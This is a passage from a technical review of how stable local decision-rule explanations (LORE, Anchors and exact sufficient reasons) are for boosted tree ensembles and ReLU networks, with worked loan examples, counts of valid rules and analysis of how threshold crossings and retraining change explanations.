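The averages use the best settings for each method. Piaggesi and colleagues ran LORE with 300 or 1,000 neighbours and with one, five or ten trees, and Anchors with a beam width of 4 or 10. Tuning made little difference, as the typical deviation across settings and models was about 0.02 for both explainers. Wider beams and larger neighbourhoods within these ranges don't seem to make the rules stable.

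The detailed results are somewhat lower than the headline averages, probably because the headline keeps only the best result for each dataset. Averaged over the 18 datasets, LORE scores 0.16 with LightGBM and 0.17 with XGBoost, Anchors 0.17 and 0.18, and the single tree 0.38 with both. The differences between datasets are much larger than the difference between LORE and Anchors, as these scores for XGBoost show:

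| Dataset | LORE | Anchors | Single tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.033 | 0.081 | 0.107 |
| COMPAS | 0.101 | 0.154 | 0.385 |
| Wine | 0.150 | 0.229 | 0.162 |
| Titanic | 0.387 | 0.463 | 0.693 |
| Ecoli | 0.581 | 0.497 | 0.588 |

The single tree scored higher than both explainers on 14 of the 18 datasets with XGBoost and on 16 with LightGBM. Once fitted, it gives the same case the same rule every time, so it has no re-run instability. LORE and Anchors start a new random search for every neighbour, so their scores combine re-run instability with the effect of moving to another case. Piaggesi and colleagues didn't measure re-run instability separately.

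But randomness can't explain all of the instability, because the single tree also scores far below 1. It gives two neighbours the same rule if they reach the same leaf, and otherwise their rules differ in at least one condition. Its low score on German credit means that even when rules come from a fixed list, borrowers who are among each other's 20 nearest neighbours often get very different ones.

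These neighbours are real cases, and they may not be very similar. The smallest dataset, sonar, has 208 cases in two classes of roughly equal size. Twenty neighbours with the same label are about a fifth of a class, or nearly all of the class's test cases if the search is limited to the test data. A different rule for such a neighbour may be appropriate. The experiment shows how much rules vary among broadly similar cases, not whether a rule changes when someone's income is corrected by 10.

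The score is also stricter than an average, because one unusual neighbour can pull it down. Suppose each neighbour independently has either exactly the same rule as the case or one with a closeness of 0. LORE's score of 0.225 would then mean that about 82% of neighbours have the same rule, and the single tree's 0.439 would mean about 91%. But LORE would also score 0.225 if every neighbour's rule had a closeness of 0.225. These situations would look very different to a user, but we can't tell from the published averages which one occurred.

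The single tree loses most of its advantage on a second measure in the same work. For all pairs of cases with the same predicted label, Piaggesi and colleagues calculate the rank correlation of the distance between the cases with the distance between their rules. A high correlation means that the more similar two cases are, the more similar their rules tend to be. The average correlation over the datasets is 0.27 with LightGBM and 0.26 with XGBoost for Anchors, 0.25 and 0.24 for the single tree, and 0.20 and 0.22 for LORE.

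The two measures can give different results for the same explainer. An explainer that gave every case with the same prediction the same rule would get a perfect worst-neighbour score, but its rules would show no relation to the distance between cases. The single tree may therefore score higher partly because it has fewer rules. LORE and Anchors score poorly on both measures, so the worst-neighbour formula alone does not explain their low scores.

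### Thinner evidence for neural networks

There is much less evidence on rules for ReLU networks. Piaggesi and colleagues note that their method could also explain neural networks, but they tested it only on boosted trees. Amoukou and Brunel used random forests in their experiments.

Bobek and Nalepa give an example of re-run instability in which five consecutive runs on the same data produced five different explanations of one case. They attribute such changes to the random data that existing explainers generate. This one example shows that the problem occurs, but not how often or whether it is worse for networks than for trees.

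Bobek and Nalepa's own explainer, LUX, relies mainly on real cases and selects them without random draws. They report that it outperforms LORE, Anchors and EXPLAN in simplicity, fidelity and consistency. But "consistency" here means agreement with SHAP's feature weights, which LUX uses to choose its conditions, and this gives it an advantage. An explainer can also agree well with SHAP on average and still give a different rule in the next run, so the comparison doesn't show how much more stable LUX is than LORE or Anchors when the same case is explained again.

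Most of the measurements on networks, such as those by Meyer and colleagues, are of feature weights, which are a poor substitute for measurements of rules. In the boosted-tree experiment by Piaggesi and colleagues, for example, LIME's weights had a worst-neighbour score of 0.978 and SHAP's only 0.373 for the same models. These scores use the angle between two lists of weights, so they aren't on the same scale as the scores for rules. But when the scores for two kinds of weights differ this much, we can't use either to infer how stable a rule would be.

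Anchors and LORE will probably still give somewhat different rules for a network when they are run again, because both use random draws whatever the model. Measuring how often the rules change would require repeated runs.

Piaggesi and colleagues, like Amoukou and Brunel, compared rules for a fixed model, so their results also don't show how much the rules change when either kind of model is retrained. For example, they don't show how many applicants would get a different rule after a lender's next routine update.

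## Why one prediction has many valid rules

A single prediction can have many valid and equally short rules that explain it. Even an explainer that drew no random cases and made no errors would often have to choose among them, so better sampling alone would not make local decision rules stable.

### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

Anchors estimates how often a rule holds, whereas exact explainers look for features that guarantee the prediction. Write f for the model, v for the case being explained and c for its predicted class. A set S of features is sufficient if

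f(x) = c for every input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S

The features outside S can take any values. A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set. When used as a rule, it has a precision of 1 under every distribution of comparison cases.

A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features whose values could change the prediction. More exactly, a set C can change the prediction if

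f(x) ≠ c for at least one input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside C

and C is a contrastive explanation if no smaller set inside it can do the same.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, illustrate both definitions with a model that outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 or if x₃ is 1. In terms of loans, it could be a model that refuses young clerks and everyone with a low income:

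| Age ≤ 25 | Clerk | Income ≤ 900 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | grant |
| no | no | yes | deny |
| no | yes | no | grant |
| no | yes | yes | deny |
| yes | no | no | grant |
| yes | no | yes | deny |
| yes | yes | no | deny |
| yes | yes | yes | deny |

The instance being explained is the fifth row, a young applicant with another job and a higher income. The only sufficient reason for "grant" is {job, income}, because fixing those two values gives "grant" at any age. The contrastive explanations are {job} and {income}, since changing either one leads to "deny".

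The applicant in the last row, who meets all three conditions, has two sufficient reasons:

income ≤ 900 → deny

age ≤ 25 and job = clerk → deny

Both rules are true of the applicant, have no exceptions and contain no unnecessary conditions. They share no features, so their Jaccard coefficient is 0. An explainer could return one rule on one run and the other on the next, and both explanations would be correct.

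Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa, so each collection determines the other. A hitting set contains at least one element from each set in a collection, and it is minimal if removing any element would stop it from being a hitting set. For the applicant in the last row, the contrastive explanations are {age, income} and {job, income}. Income alone hits both, as do age and job together, so the two sufficient reasons are {income} and {age, job}.

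The proof relies on an older theorem about inconsistent logical formulas, but the idea is simple. If S shares no feature with some contrastive explanation C, changing the features in C can change the prediction while S stays fixed, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, changing some features outside S alters the prediction, and those features include a contrastive explanation that shares no feature with S.

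A feature that can change the prediction on its own therefore belongs to every sufficient reason. A feature appears in at least one sufficient reason if and only if it appears in at least one contrastive explanation (*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, 2022).

A sufficient reason fixes each of its features at one value, but a local decision rule usually allows a range. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) extends the definitions to sets of values and finds that the duality still holds. With ranges, however, the same features can give more than one rule. Suppose a model refuses everyone aged 25 or younger with an income of up to 1,200, and everyone aged 30 or younger with an income of up to 900, but not everyone aged 30 or younger with an income of up to 1,200. Neither of the first two rules can then be widened to include the other.

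### A majority vote with 352,716 sufficient reasons

Suppose a boosted ensemble consists of 21 trees, each with a single split on its own yes-or-no feature. Each tree adds 1 to the score if its feature is "yes" and subtracts 1 if it is "no", and the model outputs "yes" if the score is above zero. The case to explain has the value "yes" on all 21 features, so its score is 21.

Any 11 of these features guarantee the prediction. If the other ten all changed to "no", the score would still be 11 − 10 = 1. Ten features are not enough, because the other 11 could bring the score down to 10 − 11 = −1. Every set of 11 features is therefore a sufficient reason, and there are no others. Their number is

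21! / (11! × 10!) = 352,716

All of these rules are equally short. The duality holds here too. Changing the output requires changing 11 features to "no", so every set of 11 features is also a contrastive explanation, and any two sets of 11 out of 21 features must overlap.

Nothing in the model makes one of these reasons better than the others, so which one is returned depends on the search method. A common exact method starts with all the features and goes through them in order, dropping each one if the rest still guarantee the prediction. If it starts with feature 1, it drops features 1 to 10 and returns 11 to 21. If it starts with feature 21, it drops 21 to 12 and returns 1 to 11. Reversing the table's columns therefore gives a reason that shares only feature 11 with the original. With a fixed order, the method returns the same reason every time, which may be mistaken for evidence that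 there are no others.

An explainer that chose at random among the valid rules would look extremely unstable, although every rule it returned would be correct. In 50 runs, the chance of a repeat is about 0.3%, so it would almost certainly return 50 different rules, the maximum for Amoukou and Brunel's count of distinct rules. Two such rules would share, on average, 5.8 of the 11 features in each, for an average Jaccard coefficient of about 0.36.

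All 352,716 reasons remain valid when the trees' votes are unequal, as long as the largest vote is less than 10% larger than the smallest, because any 11 trees then still outweigh the other ten. ReLU networks can have the same problem. If yes-or-no features are coded as 1 and 0, a single ReLU unit that computes max(0, x₁ + … + x₂₁ − 10) gives the same predictions as the trees when any output above zero means "yes".

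In this model, predictions with clearer majorities have more competing explanations. A case with 15 votes for "yes" has 1,365 sufficient reasons, while a case with 11 has only one. Sampling noise in Anchors, by contrast, may cause more changes in the explanation near the decision boundary.

### Precision, length and coverage as criteria

Anchors requires only high precision rather than a guarantee, so more rules are acceptable. Suppose that in the comparison cases each of the 21 features is independently "yes" half the time. A rule that requires "yes" on six features has a precision of 0.941, and one that requires it on seven has a precision of 0.971. With a threshold of 0.95, the shortest acceptable rules have seven conditions instead of 11.

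There are 116,280 of these seven-condition rules, fewer than the 352,716 sufficient reasons. But if we count rules of every length, the case satisfies 2,097,152 conjunctions, of which half guarantee the prediction and 96% reach a precision of 0.95. The seven-condition rules all have exactly the same precision and coverage, so taking more samples can't establish that one is better, though it would help if they differed slightly.

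The acceptable rules also depend on the comparison cases. If each feature is "yes" 70% of the time, the empty rule has a precision of 0.974, so the explainer doesn't need any conditions. The sufficient reasons stay the same, because their definition doesn't involve a distribution.

Adding a condition to a rule can lower its precision, although it can't break a guarantee. Suppose the model refuses 384 of the 400 past applicants who satisfy a rule, but only 30 of the 40 homeowners among them. Adding "housing = owned" reduces the precision from 0.96 to 0.75. An explainer that drops conditions one at a time can therefore stop too early, because removing any single condition may put precision below the threshold even when removing two together would meet it.

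When several rules are acceptable, the choice between them depends on the explainer's criterion. Many exact explainers search for the rule with the fewest features, while Anchors searches for the one with the largest coverage, and these can be different rules. For the applicant with two sufficient reasons, suppose that 5% of past applicants have an income of at most 900 and 8% are clerks aged 25 or younger. The income rule is then the shortest, but the rule about age and job has larger coverage.

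Coverage can also break the tie in the majority vote, but only by using information from outside the model. If the features are independent and some are "yes" more often than others, the sufficient reason with the largest coverage consists of the 11 features that are most often "yes". Two lenders with the same model but different customers could therefore give the same applicant different explanations.

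### Proofs and counts for trees, ensembles and networks

Even a shallow decision tree can give one input an enormous number of sufficient reasons. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, prove that a tree of depth log₂(n + 1) on n yes-or-no features can have at least

(3/2)^((n + 1)/2)

of them, rounded down. With 63 features, the tree has a depth of six, so it tests at most six features of any input. An input can nevertheless have more than 430,000 sufficient reasons. This is possible because a reason doesn't have to fix the feature at the top of the tree. It can instead guarantee the same output in both branches below, and the same choice comes up again at each lower node.

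Accepting only the shortest reasons can still leave many to choose from, because Audemard and colleagues also prove that the number of shortest reasons can grow exponentially. In their experiments, though, it greatly reduced the number. They trained unpruned trees on 90 datasets and counted the reasons for up to 100 test cases per tree. On the Lending Club loans, the median was about 459 trillion sufficient reasons per case, compared with three shortest ones. On COMPAS, the medians were 16 and two. They treat every threshold test as a separate feature, so "income ≤ 900" and "income ≤ 1,400" count as two, which probably raises the totals.

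The counts for boosted trees are much lower, partly because Ignatiev and colleagues treat each column of the table as one feature. In 2020 they trained XGBoost models with 50 trees of depth 3 per class and listed every sufficient reason for every distinct case. The average was 1.8 reasons per case on the Lending Club loans, 2.5 on COMPAS, 9.4 on Adult, 16.4 on the data about released prisoners and 59.2 on German credit. A typical borrower in the German data could therefore receive any of dozens of correct explanations.

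On COMPAS, there seem to be too few exact reasons per prediction to explain all the instability of Anchors. Amoukou and Brunel found an average of seven different Anchors rules for the same case, compared with 2.5 sufficient reasons here. But they explained a random forest, and Anchors' precision criterion accepts many rules that don't guarantee the prediction, so the difference between the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

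How hard it is to find a sufficient reason depends on the model. For a single tree, dropping features one at a time finds one quickly. Finding a shortest sufficient reason is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

Even checking whether a set of features guarantees an ensemble's prediction can be hard, because the explainer has to rule out counterexamples among a huge number of combinations of leaves. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) describes finding any sufficient reason as NP-hard. Finding a shortest one is hard for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder still. This task involves searching through sets of features, and testing each set requires another search for counterexamples. The paper cites these results for models written as logical constraints in general, and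 doesn't prove them separately for boosted trees or ReLU networks.

When Ignatiev and colleagues replaced incorrect Anchors rules with exact ones on the German credit dataset, finding a sufficient reason took 8.3 seconds on average, and finding a shortest one took 63. Because of the duality, an explainer can also find a shortest reason by computing contrastive explanations and then looking for a smallest set of features that includes at least one from each. This is also NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) describes it as often more efficient than a direct search.

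### Exact explainers in 2026

Exact explanation is now fast for small and medium-sized models on tabular data. In their 2026 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues used a laptop to explain the same 3,755 predictions for both XGBoost ensembles and ReLU networks. The predictions came from 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features and 59 to 58,000 rows.

For XGBoost, the explainer uses a MaxSAT solver, which finds a solution that satisfies every hard constraint and maximises the total weight of the soft constraints it satisfies. The hard constraints describe the paths through the trees, and the leaf scores supply the weights. To test a set of features, the explainer fixes their values and uses the solver to search for an input with those values that the model would assign to another class. If no such input exists, the set is sufficient.

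For ReLU networks, they use mixed-integer linear programming, which handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A unit's weighted sum s becomes

s = p − n, with p ≥ 0 and n ≥ 0

and an extra variable, which is either 0 or 1, forces p or n to be zero. The unit's output is then p, which equals max(0, s). The solver searches for a counterexample across all units at once. It only counts a change of class if the other class leads by at least 0.0001, so the guarantee excludes extremely narrow changes.

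| | XGBoost | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 50 trees per class, depth 3 or 4 | Hidden layers of 16 and 8 units |
| Features in a sufficient reason, mean (median) | 9.0 (8) | 19.7 (15) |
| Seconds to find it, mean (median) | 1.53 (0.27) | 0.24 (0.08) |
| Features in a contrastive explanation, mean (median) | 1.97 (1) | 2.06 (1) |
| Seconds to find it, mean (median) | 0.78 (0.18) | 0.06 (0.03) |

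None of these searches reached the five-minute limit. The times for XGBoost leave out the one-off work of translating the model into constraints.

The ensembles are realistic in size, with up to 550 trees on datasets with 11 classes, but the networks are tiny. The largest has 1,121 parameters, whereas the plain network in *OmniTabBench* has more than 65,000 weights between its two hidden layers alone. The short run times for the tiny networks therefore don't show that exact explanation would be practical for a network as large as the one in *OmniTabBench*.

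The sufficient reasons are also long. The datasets have about 27 features on average, and a rule for a network often has to fix most of them. One cause is that the prediction must hold for all values of the other features, including combinations no real person has, such as an age of 19 and 30 years of employment.

The short contrastive explanations suggest that sufficient reasons vary less in practice than in the majority vote. Their median length is one, so in at least half of the cases, changing a single feature could change the prediction. By the duality, that feature belongs to every sufficient reason for the case, whereas the majority vote has no such feature.

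But the explainer returns only one possible reason, and the order in which it tests the features can affect which one. Listing all the alternatives takes much longer than finding one. For XGBoost, Ignatiev and colleagues tried to find every way to change the prediction by altering as few features as possible. In 428 of the 3,755 cases, the search didn't finish within five minutes. In the others, it found a median of 19 ways and a maximum of 17,697.

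### The 2019 check of Anchors rules

Exact methods can also test whether rules from Anchors have exceptions. Ignatiev and colleagues did this in 2019 with their exact explainer, XPlainer, for XGBoost models with 50 trees per class and a depth of 3. They ran Anchors on every distinct case in five datasets, then used a solver to search for an input that satisfied the rule but got a different prediction. If the solver found one, they classed the rule as "optimistic", meaning incorrect. If it found none and the rule still held without some of its conditions, they classed the rule as "pessimistic", meaning redundant.

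They illustrate the test with a much smaller XGBoost model that sorts animals into seven classes, with one single-split tree per class. For a pit viper, Anchors returned the rule

no hair and no milk and not toothed and no fins → reptile

A toad satisfies all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. XPlainer repaired the rule:

no feathers and no milk and backbone and no fins and no legs and tail → reptile

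This rule has no exceptions, but it isn't the only such rule of its length. The scores the paper lists for all seven trees show that "venomous" could replace "tail". A venomous animal scores 0.029 for reptile, and an animal without a tail scores only 0.008 for amphibian, so the prediction stays "reptile" with or without a tail. The method drops whichever of the two features it tests first, so the exact explanation depends on the order of the features, even with only seven tiny trees.

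On the five larger datasets, most Anchors rules turned out to be incorrect, with one exception:

| Dataset | Incorrect | Redundant | Correct and minimal | Conditions, Anchors | Conditions, shortest exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Lending Club | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Released prisoners | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| COMPAS | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% | 2.2 | 3.6 |
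| German credit | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2.2 | 6.3 |

The shares of redundant rules look small partly because few rules were correct. Among the correct rules, about 8% were redundant on Adult and 11% on COMPAS. On German credit and the data about released prisoners, about two-thirds of the correct rules were redundant, but very few rules were correct.

"Incorrect" is a strict label here because a single counterexample makes a rule incorrect, even if no real applicant resembles it. Anchors allows exceptions by design, and the average precision of 96.2% that Ribeiro and colleagues measured on Adult is compatible with 80.5% of rules failing the exact test. In the majority vote, every seven-condition rule would fail that test despite a precision of 0.971.

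The results therefore show that most Anchors rules can't be read as guarantees, but they don't show that the rules are imprecise on realistic cases. A guarantee often requires a longer rule; on German credit, the shortest exact rules have almost three times as many conditions as those from Anchors. The Lending Club model is the exception because one or two features usually guarantee its predictions, which also leaves few alternative reasons.

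## Boosted trees: how crossing a threshold changes the rule

The score of a gradient-boosted ensemble stays constant while each of an applicant's values stays within a small range, and it can jump when a value crosses one of the thresholds in the trees. Many of these jumps don't change the predicted class, but they can still change which rules are valid for the applicant.

### Cells and the grid of thresholds

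Each leaf of a decision tree corresponds to a box in feature space. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, build these boxes by following the tests down the tree. Before the first test, the box contains every possible case. The test "income ≤ 900" then gives one branch an upper bound of 900 on income and the other branch a lower bound of 900. At the leaf, the box has the form

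(l₁, r₁] × (l₂, r₂] × … × (l_d, r_d]

where the bounds are infinite for any feature that the tree doesn't test on the way.

A case reaches exactly one leaf in each tree, and the overlap of these leaf boxes is the case's cell. The cell is also a box. On each feature, its lower bound is the highest of the leaf boxes' lower bounds, and its upper bound is the lowest of their upper bounds. Each tree's output is constant inside a cell, so the sum of the trees is constant there too.

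Take an ensemble of two small trees that outputs "deny" for scores above zero. The first tree tests income, and then tests age only if income is at most 900. It adds 1 for low earners aged 25 or younger, subtracts 0.5 for older low earners and subtracts 1 for everyone else. The second tree adds 0.2 if income is at most 1,400 and otherwise subtracts 0.2. This ensemble has four cells:

| Income | Age | Score | Output |
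|---|---|---|---|
| up to 900 | up to 25 | 1.2 | deny |
| up to 900 | over 25 | −0.3 | grant |
| over 900, up to 1,400 | any | −0.8 | grant |
| over 1,400 | any | −1.2 | grant |

The trees have three and two leaves, which makes six pairs of leaves. Two of these pairs have no cell, because no income is both at most 900 and above 1,400. In general, T trees with L leaves each have at most Lᵀ cells (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2023, *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*). For 100 trees of depth 6, the limit is 64¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰.

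Counting thresholds gives a much lower limit. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, turn every threshold into a yes-or-no question about whether the case lies below it. The answers depend on each other, because an income below 900 is also below 1,400. If feature j has K_j distinct thresholds, only K_j + 1 patterns of answers are possible. Combining the patterns for all features divides the space into a grid, and the number of boxes in it is

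(K₁ + 1) × (K₂ + 1) × … × (K_d + 1)

In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) use the same formula to replace an ensemble with a single equivalent tree. Each cell consists of one or more grid boxes, so there can't be more cells than grid boxes. The two small trees have 3 × 2 = 6 grid boxes and four cells. A tree of depth 6 has up to 63 tests, so 100 such trees have up to 6,300. If these all use different thresholds and are split evenly among ten features, the limit is 631¹⁰ cells, or about 10²⁸.

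In practice, two people rarely share a cell. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada counted the cells in random forests and found more than a million after a handful of trees, by which point nearly every record had its own cell. Their trees were fully grown, with an average depth between 8.9 and 48.9 depending on the dataset. Shallow boosted trees would divide the data more slowly, but boosted ensembles often have hundreds of trees.

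The grid lines can change a rule without changing the score. When an applicant with an income of 1,000 turns 26, they stay in the same cell and keep the same score of −0.8. At 25, the only sufficient reason for "grant" is {income}, because the model refuses 25-year-olds with lower incomes. At 26, {age} is also a sufficient reason, because the model refuses nobody over 25. An explainer could now return "age > 25 → grant", although neither tree tests this applicant's age. The income rule is still valid, so this change of rule is avoidable.

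### Why boosting scatters thresholds

Boosting tends to produce many different thresholds because each tree fits the errors that the earlier trees left. Suppose the model has to predict a number equal to a person's income, with incomes spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each tree has one split. The model starts from the average, 0.5, and the first tree splits at 0.5. The model then adds a tenth of this tree's output, a common setting. For a second split at t in the lower half of the range, the reduction in squared error is

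t × ((1 − t)/2 − 0.025)² / (1 − t)

This is largest at about 0.454, so the best split has already moved away from 0.5. By symmetry, a split at 0.546 is just as good. If the second tree splits at 0.454, the third splits at about 0.579 to correct the other side.

The software limits this scattering. By default, XGBoost and LightGBM group each feature's training values into histogram bins that hold roughly equal numbers of records, and they place thresholds only at the bin edges. The default maximum is 256 bins per feature in XGBoost and 255 in LightGBM. These bins are used to train the model and are unrelated to the quartile bins in Anchors. With ten features and 256 bins each, there are at most 2,550 possible thresholds for the 6,300 tests, which means many tests must share a threshold. The maximum number of cells falls to 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴.

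The shape of the trees also matters. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the lender Discover, describes how it differs among three popular packages. By default, XGBoost grows a tree level by level, while LightGBM grows it leaf by leaf, which can make some paths much longer than others. CatBoost uses the same feature and threshold for every test on a level, so a tree of depth 6 has at most six thresholds instead of 63. With ten features, 100 such trees have at most 600 thresholds and 61¹⁰ cells, or about 7 × 10¹⁷.

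### How many tests a small move flips

In an ensemble of 100 trees of depth 6, an applicant passes through 600 tests. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1 and every threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range. If a value moves up by 0.01, a test on it flips only when the threshold lies in the gap, which has a probability of 0.01. Moving all the features by 0.01 therefore flips, on average,

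600 × 0.01 = 6

tests. The chance that none flips is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so the applicant almost certainly ends up in another cell. If only one of ten features moves and 60 tests use it, the average is 0.6 flips, and the chance of at least one is about 45%.

The estimate is too low if trees test the same feature repeatedly. Each further test on income divides a range that earlier tests have narrowed, so its threshold tends to be closer to the applicant's value. In the extreme case, every tree tests a single feature and halves the remaining range each time. Each tree's 63 thresholds are then 1/64 apart, and a move of 0.01 flips an average of 0.63 tests per tree, or 63 across the ensemble.

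Thresholds are also closer together where there are more data, because the histogram bins hold similar numbers of records. If half of all applicants have incomes within one tenth of the range, about half of the possible income thresholds lie there, making them about five times as dense as assumed in the estimate.

Other properties of real tables make the estimate too high. A move of 0.01 is meaningless for a yes-or-no feature, so if half the tests use such features, the average falls to three. Many trees also stop growing before the maximum depth, which leaves fewer tests to flip. When tests share thresholds, the average remains six, but several tests flip together. With 200 distinct thresholds on the applicant's paths, each in three tests, the chance that nothing flips rises from 0.2% to 13%. For a table of mostly continuous features, six is probably too low, but the right number depends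 on the model.

### What one flipped test does to the valid rules

In the majority vote of 21 trees, a flip can invalidate a rule without changing the prediction. Each tree tests whether its own numerical feature is above 0.5 and votes "yes" if it is. The case to explain is above 0.5 on all 21 features, so its score is 21, and any 11 of the features form a sufficient reason.

Now one feature falls from 0.505 to 0.495. Its tree subtracts 1 instead of adding 1, and the score falls to 19. The prediction is still "yes", but every earlier reason that included this feature is now invalid. There are

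20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

of these, which is 11/21 or 52% of the original 352,716. The other 48% remain valid. No new reasons appear, because a feature below 0.5 doesn't help to guarantee a "yes". If a second feature also falls below its threshold, 21% of the original reasons survive. After six such falls the score is still 9, but only 0.4% survive.

How much the explanation changes depends on how the explainer searches. The exact method that drops features in order, starting with feature 1, originally returned a rule on features 11 to 21. If feature 1 falls below its threshold, the method returns the same rule. If feature 15 falls below its threshold, the method returns a rule on features 10 to 14 and 16 to 21, and the Jaccard coefficient between the two feature sets is 10/12, or 0.83. The method had to replace feature 15, here with feature 10, because the old rule required feature 15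 to be above 0.5.

### Explainers that use the trees and explainers that sample

If an explainer builds its rule from the cell or from the paths through the trees, the rule changes with every flip on those paths. The simplest such rule consists of the cell's bounds. In the two-tree example, the rule for an applicant with an income of 1,000 would be "income above 900 and at most 1,400 → grant". This rule has no exceptions, but it stops applying as soon as the income leaves the cell. With hundreds of trees, such a rule would put narrow limits on almost every numerical feature.

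Feature weights behave similarly. Filom and colleagues prove that, for a decision tree, two common kinds of Shapley value are constant within each grid box and can change only at a threshold. Pala and García-Cuesta (2024) describe "regions of explanation constancy" for SHAP on random forests in *Combination of Weak Learners eXplanations to Improve Random Forest eXplicability Robustness*. Two cases fall into different regions if even one tree sends them down different branches, even if the forest makes the same prediction for both. Pala and García-Cuesta also found that the local Lipschitz estimate becomes very large near a threshold, and that this happens more often as the number of trees grows.

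Each tree in a large ensemble contributes a small part of the total, so a single flip usually changes the weights only a little, but it can still make a rule false.

Anchors and LORE don't use the trees' thresholds. The six flips in the estimate don't affect Anchors unless they change the prediction or the same move crosses one of Anchors' own bin edges. LORE receives only the predicted classes of the neighbours it generates, so crossing a threshold in the model has no special effect on it either.

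The cells therefore don't directly explain why Anchors and LORE are unstable in the experiments on tree ensembles. The trees still affect both explainers indirectly, because they determine which combinations of values lead to a refusal, and thus how precise a rule is over a wider region.

### How close the decision boundary is

The distance to the decision boundary limits how far an input can move before a change of rule is legitimate. Chen and colleagues measured this distance for XGBoost models. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and computed

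r* = the smallest ε for which changing each feature by at most ε can change the prediction

The r* values are averages over 500 cases, or over 50 where the exact computation took too long. The table leaves out the image datasets. "Robust" models come from a training method that chooses each split by its worst-case result when the inputs shift.

| Dataset | Mean r*, standard model | Mean r*, robust model |
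|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.210 | 0.400 |
| Diabetes | 0.049 | 0.112 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| Forest cover types | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.0028 | 0.0084 |
| Web spam | 0.00076 | 0.015 |

On the diabetes data, the prediction for an average case stays the same under any move of up to about 0.05. Under the assumptions of the earlier estimate, a move of that size would change the outcome of about six of the 120 tests in even a small ensemble of 20 trees of depth 6. An explanation based on the trees can therefore easily change while the prediction stays the same. But on HIGGS, a move of less than 0.01 in the wrong direction can change the average case's prediction, so an experiment on input instability there has to check the predicted class after every move.

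These are worst-case distances, and an ordinary correction to someone's data is unlikely to go in the worst direction. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), optimised shifts of at most 0.5 standard deviations per feature fooled an XGBoost model of network traffic in 65% of cases, compared with 26% for random shifts of the same maximum size.

Some decision boundaries near an input have no basis in the training data. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested a boosted model trained on the ijcnn1 dataset near 2,200 test cases and found 258 places where a small change in the input changed the prediction. In 35 of them, nearby training records had different labels, so a boundary was expected. In 137, all the nearby records had the same label. The other 86 had too few nearby records to judge.

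Chandra and colleagues also found "glitches" in almost every model they examined. In a glitch, the prediction changes and then changes back as one feature rises slightly. In an XGBoost model for breast cancer, the predicted likelihood of malignancy dropped sharply and then rose again within a tiny range of one measurement, with the others held fixed. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

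A glitch can split a simple rule in two. Suppose a model denies every applicant with an income of at most 900, except those between 640 and 645. The rule "income ≤ 900 → deny" then no longer always holds. An exact explainer would have to give an applicant earning 639 the range up to 640, and one earning 646 the range from 645 to 900. Anchors could still give both applicants the original rule, as long as few comparison cases fall between 640 and 645.

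A confident prediction can be close to the boundary. In *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019), Einziger and colleagues conclude that a boosted model's confidence is a poor guide to its robustness. They also found that models with shallower trees tended to be more robust, even at similar accuracy. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (2022) compares several kinds of ensemble on images. Overall, XGBoost's predictions could be altered with the smallest changes, although the model was extremely confident in them. A lender therefore can't assume that a very high score makes an applicant's prediction stable.

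### What changes when the trees are refitted

As in LORE's tree, a few rows of data can decide between two almost equally good splits, so retraining can move the thresholds themselves. Leo Breiman made this instability central to his 1996 work on bagging, which averages models fitted to resampled data. He argued that bagging improves accuracy because the underlying predictor is unstable, according to Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick's *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026).

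Edelhertz and colleagues measured how often refitting changes a single tree's predictions. Their tree used interviews with relatives to assign each death to one of five causes, and was trained on 6,115 records. Leaving out one record changed an average of 0.2% of predictions, but refitting on a bootstrap sample, which draws the same number of records with replacement and so omits about 37% of them, changed 31.7%. Averaging many trees reduced this to 12.5%. These figures don't show how often the tree's splits changed while its predictions stayed the same, which is what matters for how stable rules are under retraining.

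In boosting, each split affects the trees that follow. In the income example, the second tree could split at either 0.454 or 0.546 with equal benefit. If a few rows make 0.454 slightly better, the third tree splits at about 0.579, and if they make 0.546 slightly better, it splits at about 0.421. With more trees, both ensembles will approximate the same straight line, but their cells will differ. The histogram bins can also shift, because their edges depend on the training data. After a lender adds a year of new applications, the edge at 900 might move to 915.

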